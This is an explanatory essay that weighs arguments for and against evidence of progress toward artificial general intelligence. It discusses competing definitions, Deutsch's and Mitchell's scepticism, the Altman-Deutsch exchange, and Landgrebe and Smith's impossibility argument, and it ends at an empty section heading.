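# Is there evidence of progress toward artificial general intelligence? The arguments for and against

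## What it means to say there is no evidence of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), the idea has gone over the last decade from far-fetched speculation to something that many of the largest AI organisations hope to build within about ten years.

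Some physicists, philosophers and computer scientists say there is no evidence of progress toward AGI, though they often concede that computers now do things no computer did before. Whether these two claims are consistent depends on what they mean by AGI, progress and evidence.

### The machines in question

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is narrow. So are programs that predict protein shapes, an example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Being better than people at one thing doesn't make a machine general. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has been better than any human at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody describes it as AGI.

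A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is harder to classify. It is a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. Engineers train it to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason. Nobody designs an LLM only to translate or only to debug code, and the same model does both.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on both how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the scheme, AlphaGo performs at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults but is narrow, while the chatbots of around 2024 are general but only "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person. *Defining AI Agents* reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and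 Gabriel, who would prefer five degrees of generality to a choice between narrow and general. With degrees, a machine that takes on more kinds of task counts as making progress toward generality, whereas it may show none if the only options are narrow and general.

Researchers compare systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Often a group of people has done the same tasks for comparison. A score measures performance on those tasks, and drawing a conclusion about intelligence from it requires a further argument.

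### Two definitions, two answers

Anyone who asks how near AGI is has to settle first what would count as AGI, and the field has not settled it. Some people define it by benchmark scores, others by a machine's internal workings, its economic impact or "vibes", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores machines on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities widely used by psychologists. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability is worth ten points, and a machine that scores 100 is an AGI. OpenAI's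 GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. On this definition, there has plainly been measurable progress.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, defines AGI by a single ability, creating new explanations. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that this ability sets people apart and would set an AGI apart, and that it works by guessing and then criticising the guesses. A program with that ability would differ in kind from every other program. By this definition, a machine could gain thirty points in reading, arithmetic and hearing without making any progress toward AGI. Deutsch was writing years before the first GPT model, but his definition applies equally to LLMs.

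Both definitions have drawbacks. Deutsch's has no scale, so a person who adopts it cannot report that a machine is partly there. For machines that do not yet create explanations, "no progress" almost follows from the definition alone. Hendrycks and colleagues do have a scale, but it depends on their choice to count ten abilities equally and add them up. Of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, seven came from on-the-spot reasoning, six from mathematics and six from hearing. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Someone who thinks that a mind is only as general as its weakest part could conclude from the same scores that there has been no progress. Burnell and colleagues, who use their own list of ten faculties, lend that reading some support, because they expect a system with a significant weakness in even one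 faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made a similar comparison across more definitions. The paper tested the strong claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under psychometric definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, or under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions gave no result because they require data on machines replacing workers, which was missing. This is one person's scoring of evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones says that others need to repeat it. Even so, it is hard to attribute the different verdicts to ignorance of what the systems can do.

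One response is to give up the term. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, call AGI a flawed concept and ask whether human beings are truly general. Humans may not be, which is a good objection to "general" in the sense of unlimited. It is a much weaker objection to AGI in the sense of a machine with the range that people have, since that range can have limits and still be far wider than AlphaGo's.

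### Trees and rockets

"Progress" is as hard to define as "AGI". Suppose that a group of people want to reach the moon, and every year they climb a taller tree. They get measurably higher, but climbing trees is not a step toward building a rocket. Their gain in height corresponds to *capability progress* in AI, which means that machines do more tasks, or do the same tasks better.

*Path progress* means achieving something that the builders of a finished AGI would build on. For a party trying to reach the moon, that might be a small engine that runs on a test stand but lifts nothing. *Progress in understanding* means learning more about how intelligence works, in brains or in machines. The equivalent for the moon party is the law of gravitation, which doesn't lift anyone off the ground but is needed to plot a course to the moon.

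Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces the tree-climbing comparison to the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened the claims of early AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

Kriuk (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book. Kriuk grants that making models larger has been a triumph if the aim is to cover more tasks. But it has brought only partial progress toward systems that adapt to a new task without people retuning them, and almost none toward systems that change their own structure to suit a problem. Kriuk calls the result "a very long pier" rather than a bridge. This assessment rests on Kriuk's requirement that an AGI be able to restructure itself. Readers who do not accept that requirement will think AGI is a good deal closer.

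Capability progress is the easiest of the three to observe. Path progress is the hardest, because what lies on the path depends on what AGI will look like, and nobody has built it yet. People know that trees were no use for reaching the moon because they have since gone there by rocket, but they can't yet look back from AGI in the same way. The monkey example shows that capability can grow without path progress. The two sides disagree about whether LLMs are like the tree or like a rocket engine.

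### Evidence and proof

If nobody can observe path progress directly, people have to infer it from evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Wet streets, for example, are evidence of rain but not proof, because a burst water main would wet them too. Proof would require an observation that could not occur unless the claim were true, and such observations are almost never available for forecasts about technology.

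An observation that is equally likely whether or not there is progress toward AGI is not evidence for or against it, however striking. If an LLM's training data included an exam's questions and answers, the LLM may well score high whether or not it can reason, so its score is almost no evidence of reasoning. By contrast, real evidence of progress can still be weak or outweighed by stronger evidence against it.

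Writers on AGI often fail to distinguish these cases. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, conclude that benchmark performance "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence", but they allow that a generally intelligent machine would presumably do well on benchmarks. If so, and if many machines without general intelligence do badly on them, high scores are more likely from a generally intelligent machine than from one without general intelligence. The scores are then evidence, though possibly weak evidence. The argument rules out treating them as proof. It also responds to the claim that AGI has already arrived, and there may have been a lot of progress toward AGI even if it has not.

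Taken strictly, "there is no evidence of path progress" means that nothing anyone has observed is more likely if AI is on the way to AGI than if it is not. This claim is so strong that one piece of weak evidence would refute it. Many people who say it probably mean the milder claim that the evidence is weak, that better evidence outweighs it, or that nobody has proved anything.

### How much the sceptics deny

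Sceptics also differ in how much they deny. The most sweeping claim is that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold this on mathematical grounds, and Fletcher and Khan cite Dettmers as another who denies that anyone will ever reach AGI. If they are right, no machine can be a step toward AGI, whatever its test results.

Deutsch makes the next strongest claim, that AGI is possible but the field has made no progress toward it. A summary of one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), states that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". He argues that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain.

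A more cautious sceptic says that there has been progress but no sign that it leads to AGI. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, came close to this view in 2021, when she wrote that AI keeps advancing in relatively narrow areas while "the path toward human-level AI is less clear". On this view, the field could be on the right path without researchers knowing it. The cautious claim is easier to refute than Deutsch's, because even a faint sign of progress toward AGI would disprove it, whereas Deutsch could accept that the sign exists and call it misleading. Mitchell was also writing before ChatGPT, and there is much more to examine now.

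Her claim is easy to confuse with a forecast about whether current methods will lead to AGI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods behind today's systems were unlikely to do so, according to Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, which summarises a 2025 New York Times report. A respondent could believe that and still see LLMs as progress, for example by expecting them to supply half the parts of an AGI.

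The mildest claim is that there has been progress, but not much. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to this view. They acknowledge impressive gains in fluency and narrow competence, but object that LLMs lack persistent goals and rely heavily on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. Gary Marcus, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which describes the rise from 27 to 57 as "rapid progress" and the remaining gap as substantial. These views are consistent, but a sceptic of this sort accepts that there is evidence of progress and disputes only the amount.

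People reach these conclusions for different reasons. Some argue that machines that do more tasks are no closer to general intelligence, because skill at tasks and general intelligence are different things. Others argue that no computer could have general intelligence, or that no machine could learn it from data. Still others say that present systems lack one ingredient, and that other improvements are irrelevant until someone finds it. Opponents of all these views think that brain research and artificial networks are together narrowing the gap between what brains and computers do. A related view is that LLMs' widening abilities and rising scores are themselves evidence of path progress. Some critics also compare sceptics to believers who saw God in whatever science had not yet explained, because sceptics place the missing ingredient wherever machines still fail.

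## The case that better machines are not steps toward general intelligence

David Deutsch wrote in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He did not base the claim on anything that the computers of the time did badly, and he was still defending it after ChatGPT came out.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the premise that AGI must be possible, since a general-purpose computer could emulate a brain. Others call the underlying rule the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015), which is mostly sympathetic to him, makes a simpler argument for the same premise: if a brain can do it, then presumably some machine can. The premise establishes that a suitable program exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Deutsch accepts this. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*,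 a podcast from after the release of ChatGPT, he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal computer lacks knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program.

The next premise is that the program's essential ability would be to create new explanations. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, supports this with an argument about prehistory. Early humans learned to make clothes and campfires by copying their elders. Nobody can copy behaviour that complex without working out what each part is for, such as why the other person is cutting a groove in a piece of wood. This requires guessing an explanation and correcting the guess when it fails, so even human imitation involves creating explanations. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can do this, and he wrote that no living ape and no AI existing in 2019 could imitate in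 this way.

He then argues that this ability differs in kind from what all other programs do. A programmer who wants to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can specify the correct output for each input in advance. *Creative blocks*, the longer version of Deutsch's 2012 essay, denies that anyone can specify the brain's distinctive ability this way. Suppose programmers want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. If they list the acceptable explanations beforehand, none will be new, because the programmers must already have thought of them.

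One reply is that the programmers don't need a list. They can instead specify a check, for example that an explanation must fit the existing measurements and predict some further ones, and let the program search for something that passes. Deutsch's defenders can answer that there are astronomically many candidates, and that calling creativity a search only restates the problem, since nobody knows how to search well enough. That answer is fair, but the reply still weakens Deutsch's case somewhat. If creating explanations is a kind of search, programs can get better at it by degrees, and a program that searches somewhat better than its predecessor has made some progress.

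The last premise is that nobody knows how people create explanations. In the version of the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch says that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, would have been. He blames bad philosophy. Researchers, he thinks, imagine a mind as a device that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. He agrees instead with the philosopher Karl Popper that ideas begin as guesses and experience only helps to eliminate the bad ones. Until researchers see this, he says, they can't begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do.

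If general intelligence is a single ability that a machine either has completely or lacks, if no machine has it and nobody has a theory of it, and if improving other kinds of program produces neither the ability nor the theory, then better machines are not steps toward general intelligence. The argument is vulnerable in its claim that the ability is all or nothing, and in its inference from having no theory to having made no progress.

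### Fixed goals

By 2019 Deutsch had gone further, arguing that programmers improve ordinary AI by moving away from AGI. The summary of his talk in Deutsch and Siskin describes AI as "the opposite of AGI". In chess, his example, the possible continuations form a tree far too big to search, so every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to the branches likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could choose to lose, abandon the game for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas, because its designers make it good at chess by excluding them.

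Deutsch concludes that researchers will have to drop the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. AI companies use this technique today. They first train an LLM to predict text, which is a very testable objective, and then usually reward it for answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks.

The chess example doesn't carry over well to LLMs, though. A chess program gets better by considering fewer moves. An LLM's objective stays fixed while its range of abilities grows to include some, such as translating or debugging code, that nobody wrote into the objective. Deutsch could answer that all of these abilities were already in the text that people wrote. That may be true, but it would be a different argument, about what a machine can learn from data, and it wouldn't rely on the claim that training a program means narrowing it.

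Pinker raised another difficulty in Walker's podcast. He saw why a creative machine would need freedom to use any kind of knowledge, but not why it would need freedom to choose its goals. Somebody could set it to find a new cure without giving it any wish to get up and walk around. Deutsch replied that if people in 1900 had been asked how to generate all the electricity the world would want in 2000, nobody would have pointed to the properties of the uranium atom. A machine whose designers had kept it from thinking about uranium would have got stuck. He added that a machine also needs values to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight, and that it will get stuck again if it can't revise those values.

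Pinker's argument is stronger. The uranium example shows that a machine must be open to different means, but not that it must be free to give up its goal. A chemist at a drug company may abandon one approach after another without ever giving up the search for the drug. Deutsch would probably reply that great discoveries often come to people who stopped looking and got interested in something else, and that does happen. But it is far from enough to show that a system can't be both creative and obedient, and his argument that training toward fixed goals leads away from AGI depends on that claim.

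Deutsch likes AI, though he saw "no sign" of AGI. In the same conversation, he said that he certainly didn't want anyone to take ChatGPT away from him, and that the better AI gets, the more he likes it.

### What would convince Deutsch

Since no exam result could count against Deutsch's argument, it is fair to ask what evidence he would accept against it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him a version of this question on 24 September 2025, the date given in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. According to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, Altman was on stage in Berlin at the headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer, and had just named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, when his host surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

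Altman asked Deutsch to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model can also explain how it did so, which problems it was considering and why it chose that one. Its output still looks like any other language model's, but the solution is real. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* reports that Deutsch agreed this would settle whether the model is generally intelligent.

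The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than translating them into actions. So when he agreed with Altman's example, the important part for him was that GPT-8 picked the problem and had a reason. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, which are closer to Altman's example than anything that existed in 2012. But by Deutsch's standard, a new proof isn't enough unless the machine also chose the problem and could say why.

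Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. This is a reasonable worry for anyone who defines AGI by its range, but it has less force against Deutsch, who thinks that all thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so one real case would show that a machine has the ability. A bigger problem is that a model could write a convincing story of how it made its discovery whether or not anything like it had happened, because an LLM's training data include many such accounts by scientists. If so, the story would be weak evidence, and observers would have to look inside the machine to find out whether it was true.

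Deutsch also conceded in the exchange that a language model might one day pass, so he cannot be certain that today's language models are not steps toward general intelligence. Suppose that GPT-8 passes. Its engineers will presumably have built it on GPT-7, and GPT-7 on the models before it. Deutsch could still say that GPT-8 worked because of some new idea, and that the earlier models contributed no more to it than the power supply did. He might be right, but nobody could know this without studying GPT-8.

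Like Deutsch's definition, Altman's test can't detect a machine that is partway to AGI. Deutsch made a similar point in 2019 about the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. He wrote that there is no reason to expect that the longer the judge stays unsure, the closer the program is to being a person. By the same reasoning, a GPT-7 that nearly solved quantum gravity wouldn't necessarily be close to AGI. But this also weakens Deutsch's claim that he sees "no sign" of AGI, because if his method can detect only a finished AGI, he would see no sign of one even the day before it arrived.

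### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that AI is partly there long before Deutsch did. He called it the first-step fallacy, a phrase that Mitchell traces to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that researchers have been inching along a continuum toward AI since their first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother illustrated it with a monkey that had climbed a tree and was supposedly on its way to the moon.

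Mitchell's 2021 paper lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. When a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, she says, people tend to assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which people said had begun a revolution in AI; Watson, which IBM presented as the start of a new era of computing; and OpenAI's GPT-3, which others called a step toward general intelligence.

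Mitchell doubts that better machines are steps toward general intelligence because they often got the right answers in the wrong way. A neural network may learn a shortcut, a statistical pattern that happens to accompany the correct answer in its training data, and then fail when the pattern no longer holds. It hasn't learned the concept its trainers wanted to teach, so it has nothing to apply to a new kind of problem. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus, who had called common sense the "unexpected obstacle" on the supposed continuum toward general intelligence.

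It is a mistake to assume that every improvement in AI is a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory, for example, was no reason to expect a general machine soon. But a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad, and the assumption that no improvement is a step is just as unfounded. Mitchell doesn't go that far. She wrote in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

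Her three examples also developed differently. Deep Blue got better at one game, while GPT-3's successors took on more kinds of task, as one would expect if there were a continuum from narrow to general. Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the things that come easily to people but turn out to be "the hardest challenges for machines". Chatbots now do this routinely. The same list included walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone, which an LLM doesn't attempt. A sceptic may say that chatbots converse by using cleverer shortcuts, but that changes the claim from which tasks machines can do to how they do them, and the new claim needs a different kind of evidence.

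Mitchell's more recent position is similar. According to Quanta Magazine, she argued in August 2026 that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She would like them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. If she is right, there may be no single scale from a chess computer to a person, and it would be a mistake to ask how far along it a chatbot is. But if researchers can't measure machine cognition adequately, they can't use their measurements to show either that there has been no progress or that there has been a lot.

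### A tower of stones

Sceptics have continued to argue that better narrow AI is not a step toward general intelligence. In 2021 *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, reprinted a comment from a reader, Eugene Norman, who objected to Alexander's comparison of worries about future AI to worries about future climate change. Norman argued that climate change now and climate change later are the same thing at different stages, but that nobody has shown this of narrow AI and superintelligence. He wrote that narrow AI is not certain to lead to superintelligence, then added, "In fact it won't." His reason was that there is "no becoming self aware in the algorithms", but Deutsch thinks that self-awareness in the behavioural sense is trivial to program and fairly useless.

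An analogy from the same debate supports Norman's conclusion better. A Stone Age man stacks some rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Khalifa, the half-mile-high skyscraper in Dubai. To him, both are towers and one is just taller and thinner, so he concludes that he needs more rocks. But no pile of rocks will ever become that skyscraper, because rock is the wrong material. His descendants will need to smelt iron, make high-strength steel, and invent algebra and mechanics. They will learn almost none of this by stacking rocks, and iron ore appears to have nothing to do with towers.

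This is better than the monkey analogy because it explains how someone could honestly mistake a dead end for a beginning. It also suggests looking for a limit in the material. Engineers can explain why a pile of rocks can't be tall and thin because they know how strong rock is and how much it weighs. To apply the analogy to LLMs, a sceptic would have to name the corresponding property of neural networks or of training on text, and show that it prevents them from reaching general intelligence. Several people have tried, and the analogy is only as good as their arguments, since by itself it illustrates the sceptic's view without giving evidence for it.

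The iron example is also a problem for the sceptic. The people who first heated ore in a furnace took a step toward the skyscraper, and a bigger one than anybody who stacked rocks, though none of them was thinking about tall buildings. Deutsch's uranium example has the same feature. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity in 1900, and those studying it were on the path to nuclear power without knowing the path existed. The sceptics' own examples therefore show that people can take a step toward something while nobody has any idea how to get there. Nobody knows the path to AGI, so nobody can be sure of having taken a step toward it, but somebody may have taken one.

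A sceptic can still argue from probability. Most of what Stone Age people did was not a step toward the skyscraper, and a line of research chosen without knowing the path to general intelligence is probably not a step toward it either. That is a reasonable starting point, but researchers chose neural networks, and kept them, because the networks did things that only brains had done before, so the choice was not random. How much this should change the odds depends on what the networks do and how they do it.

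LLMs also differ from a pile of rocks, which is no help in discovering steel, because programmers now use them to write software, including software for AI research. So even if LLMs contain nothing that an AGI would contain, they might speed up the people who find what it does need. This would not be path progress in the strict sense, since nobody would be building on the LLM itself, but it could still bring AGI closer.

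François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, thinks the focus on language models has slowed progress toward AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his earlier remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into an overindulgence in language models. His view is more extreme than Deutsch's in one respect, since he considers this work harmful to progress and not just useless. But his claim of a delay assumes that the field would otherwise have been moving toward AGI, which Deutsch denies.

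### Weak computers

Deutsch attributes the "long record of failure" in AGI to the field's mistaken philosophy. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied to the 2012 essay with a more mundane explanation, that early computers were too weak. If so, researchers in the 1960s would have failed even with good ideas, and we can learn little about their ideas from their failure.

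The history of neural networks gives Goertzel some support. According to Mitchell, deep neural networks had been around since the 1970s, but in the 1980s and 1990s neural networks worked well only on simple examples and could not scale up to complex problems. Then came huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, and the same basic approach produced most of the major AI advances of the 2010s, from speech recognition to protein folding. Someone who judged neural networks by their record in 1995 would have dismissed an approach that mainly needed more data and faster chips, though it also needed new ideas about training. The support is limited, however, because success at a task like speech recognition is not success at general intelligence.

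Deutsch has a good answer, because on his view speed is not what makes a program an AGI. The right program on a slow computer would still think, but slowly, and someone who understood how thinking works could write the program on paper before anyone had built a computer to run it. So weak hardware might explain why no AGI was running in 1970, but not why nobody then could say how one would work. This answer isn't decisive, though, because AI researchers have often found out which ideas work by running them, and they needed fast computers to do that.

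Goertzel's excuse also gets weaker every year. Computers are vastly more powerful than they were in 1970, or even in 2012, so if AGI still fails to appear, that failure will count for more than the early ones did. Nobody can say exactly when the excuse will stop being plausible, because estimates of how much computing a brain does differ enormously.

### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection produced human beings without a theory of intelligence, so there is at least one counterexample to the idea that one can't build a mind without understanding it. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe.

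Deutsch's account of how it happened makes the example more damaging. He says the human brain evolved because it was good at preserving the knowledge that a culture already had, and the power to create new explanations came as a by-product of this selection for accurate copying. He rejects the idea that evolution favoured people who could innovate, because for hundreds of thousands of years progress was so slow that in a typical generation nobody benefited from any. People who expect general intelligence to come out of training a network to predict human text are hoping for a rather similar by-product. Deutsch even considers trying to evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He objects that this would be monstrously cruel, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he does not say that it wouldn't work.

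Still, evolution shows only that a mind can arise without a theory, not that one is likely to. It took billions of years and involved the whole planet. We also wouldn't be here if it had failed, so the one success we know of is weak evidence of how often such a process succeeds. Deutsch would also think it important that, unlike in LLM training, nobody sets the objective of natural selection, and what helps an animal reproduce changes with its surroundings and its rivals. A defender of Deutsch can therefore accept that evolution produced a mind without a theory and deny that next-word prediction will, but must give up the general rule that there can be no progress without a theory.

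Deutsch also uses evolution at the end of the 2012 essay to argue that the answer can't be all that difficult. People can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that perhaps "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI. This is surprisingly hopeful for the leading no-progress theorist, and the argument has a gap. Those few differences operate in an animal that already has an ape's brain, with its memory, perception and ability to learn from others. If a mind requires four things and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small, but it would be useless without the rest.

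In that case, the long evolution of the ape brain was progress toward human intelligence, even though no ape ever explained anything. A visitor who came to Earth every million years to check whether any animal had created a new explanation would have found none until the most recent visit or so, while the brains that would one day create them were getting bigger. The visitor would have found the same on a planet where no thinker was ever going to appear, and would have had to look at the brains to tell the two planets apart.

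## Arguments that general intelligence cannot be computed or learned

If AGI were impossible, nothing could be a step toward it. The two most developed arguments for impossibility both use mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a generally intelligent machine would have to run a model that nobody can ever obtain. Iris van Rooij and colleagues allow that the mind may be a computation, but argue that no machine could learn to behave like a person from data in a realistic time.

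### Models of complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate an argument from their 2022 book. They argue that a computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model, such as the equations for a planet's orbit. So a computer can reproduce what a system does only if somebody has an adequate model of it. People can model what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. But they can't adequately model complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Humans are complex systems, and intelligence is something they do in their natural and social surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever be generally intelligent, however fast it is.

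They accept that people can model parts of a complex system. They regard an LLM, for instance, as a perfectly computable model of mostly correct syntax. But they deny that anyone can model the whole system, and they think intelligence requires the whole.

### Ergodicity

The mathematical part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 dice once will both give an average close to 3.5. In the formal definition, any set of states that the system never enters or leaves has probability zero or one, so the system can't get stuck in one region and miss the rest. In a non-ergodic process, what an observer sees can depend on where the process started and what has happened since.

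Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin flip multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round.

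Suppose four players start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two flips. One ends with $225, two with $90 and one with $36. Their average is $110.25, the same as growth of 5 per cent a round, yet three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is more than $13,000 because a tiny number of players win enormous amounts, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents.

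Engineers train a neural network by reducing its errors on a set of examples. These errors are a good guide to its future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a network has to handle in use will always differ from those it was trained on, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

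However, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Anyone who has watched a few rounds of the gamble can work out the two multipliers and what will happen to a typical player. A simple program could also find a way to profit. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round faces multipliers of 1.125 and 0.9, and typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round.

An even simpler case is a drawer with a double-headed coin and a double-tailed coin. Someone picks one at random and flips it forever. If many people do this, about half of all the flips will be heads, but each person will see only heads or only tails. The process is non-ergodic, and anyone can predict every later flip after seeing the first.

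Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. So their argument depends much more on the claim that these patterns are missing than on ergodicity. But people's lives are full of recurrent patterns, such as grammar, gravity and office hours, and without them nobody could learn from experience. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that these patterns are too few for a machine to become generally intelligent by learning them, and non-ergodicity doesn't show that.

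These arguments also don't justify the conclusion that failure is certain, because they show only that success isn't guaranteed. A doctor trained on the last ten years' patients has no mathematical guarantee about next year's patients either, but may still treat them successfully.

### What a network can represent

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. They showed that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can represent it.

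Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that suitable connection strengths exist, not that training will find them. This is correct, so the theorem doesn't prove that engineers can build AGI. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas nature is open and shifting, and that in a non-ergodic world there may be no stable function to match.

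The last point is weaker. A person who answers a question differently on Tuesday than on Monday may still be following one rule, if the rule's input includes what happened to them on Monday. LLMs work roughly like this within a conversation. Their connection strengths stay fixed, but each reply depends on all the text so far. Landgrebe and Smith could object that no two histories are alike, so no set of training examples could cover them all. That's true, but people never meet the same history twice either, and they can usually still respond sensibly.

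### Simulating a brain

The other objection is that a computer could emulate a brain. Deutsch bases this argument on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proposed that a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985, Deutsch extended this idea to physics, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

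Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but argue mainly that a simulation requires the equations for the system and its exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could make the measurements.

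This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle settles the matter, but it changes what "impossible" means. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, yet they accept that a brain might be simulable in principle. Their claim is that people will never be able to find the model needed to simulate it.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic world, and would not help predict an open environment. But if such a simulation were connected to a camera and a keyboard, it would hold conversations, learn new jobs and make mistakes, as the original person does. It would be an AGI by almost any definition, even though it couldn't predict its surroundings any better than the person can.

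### Imperfect models

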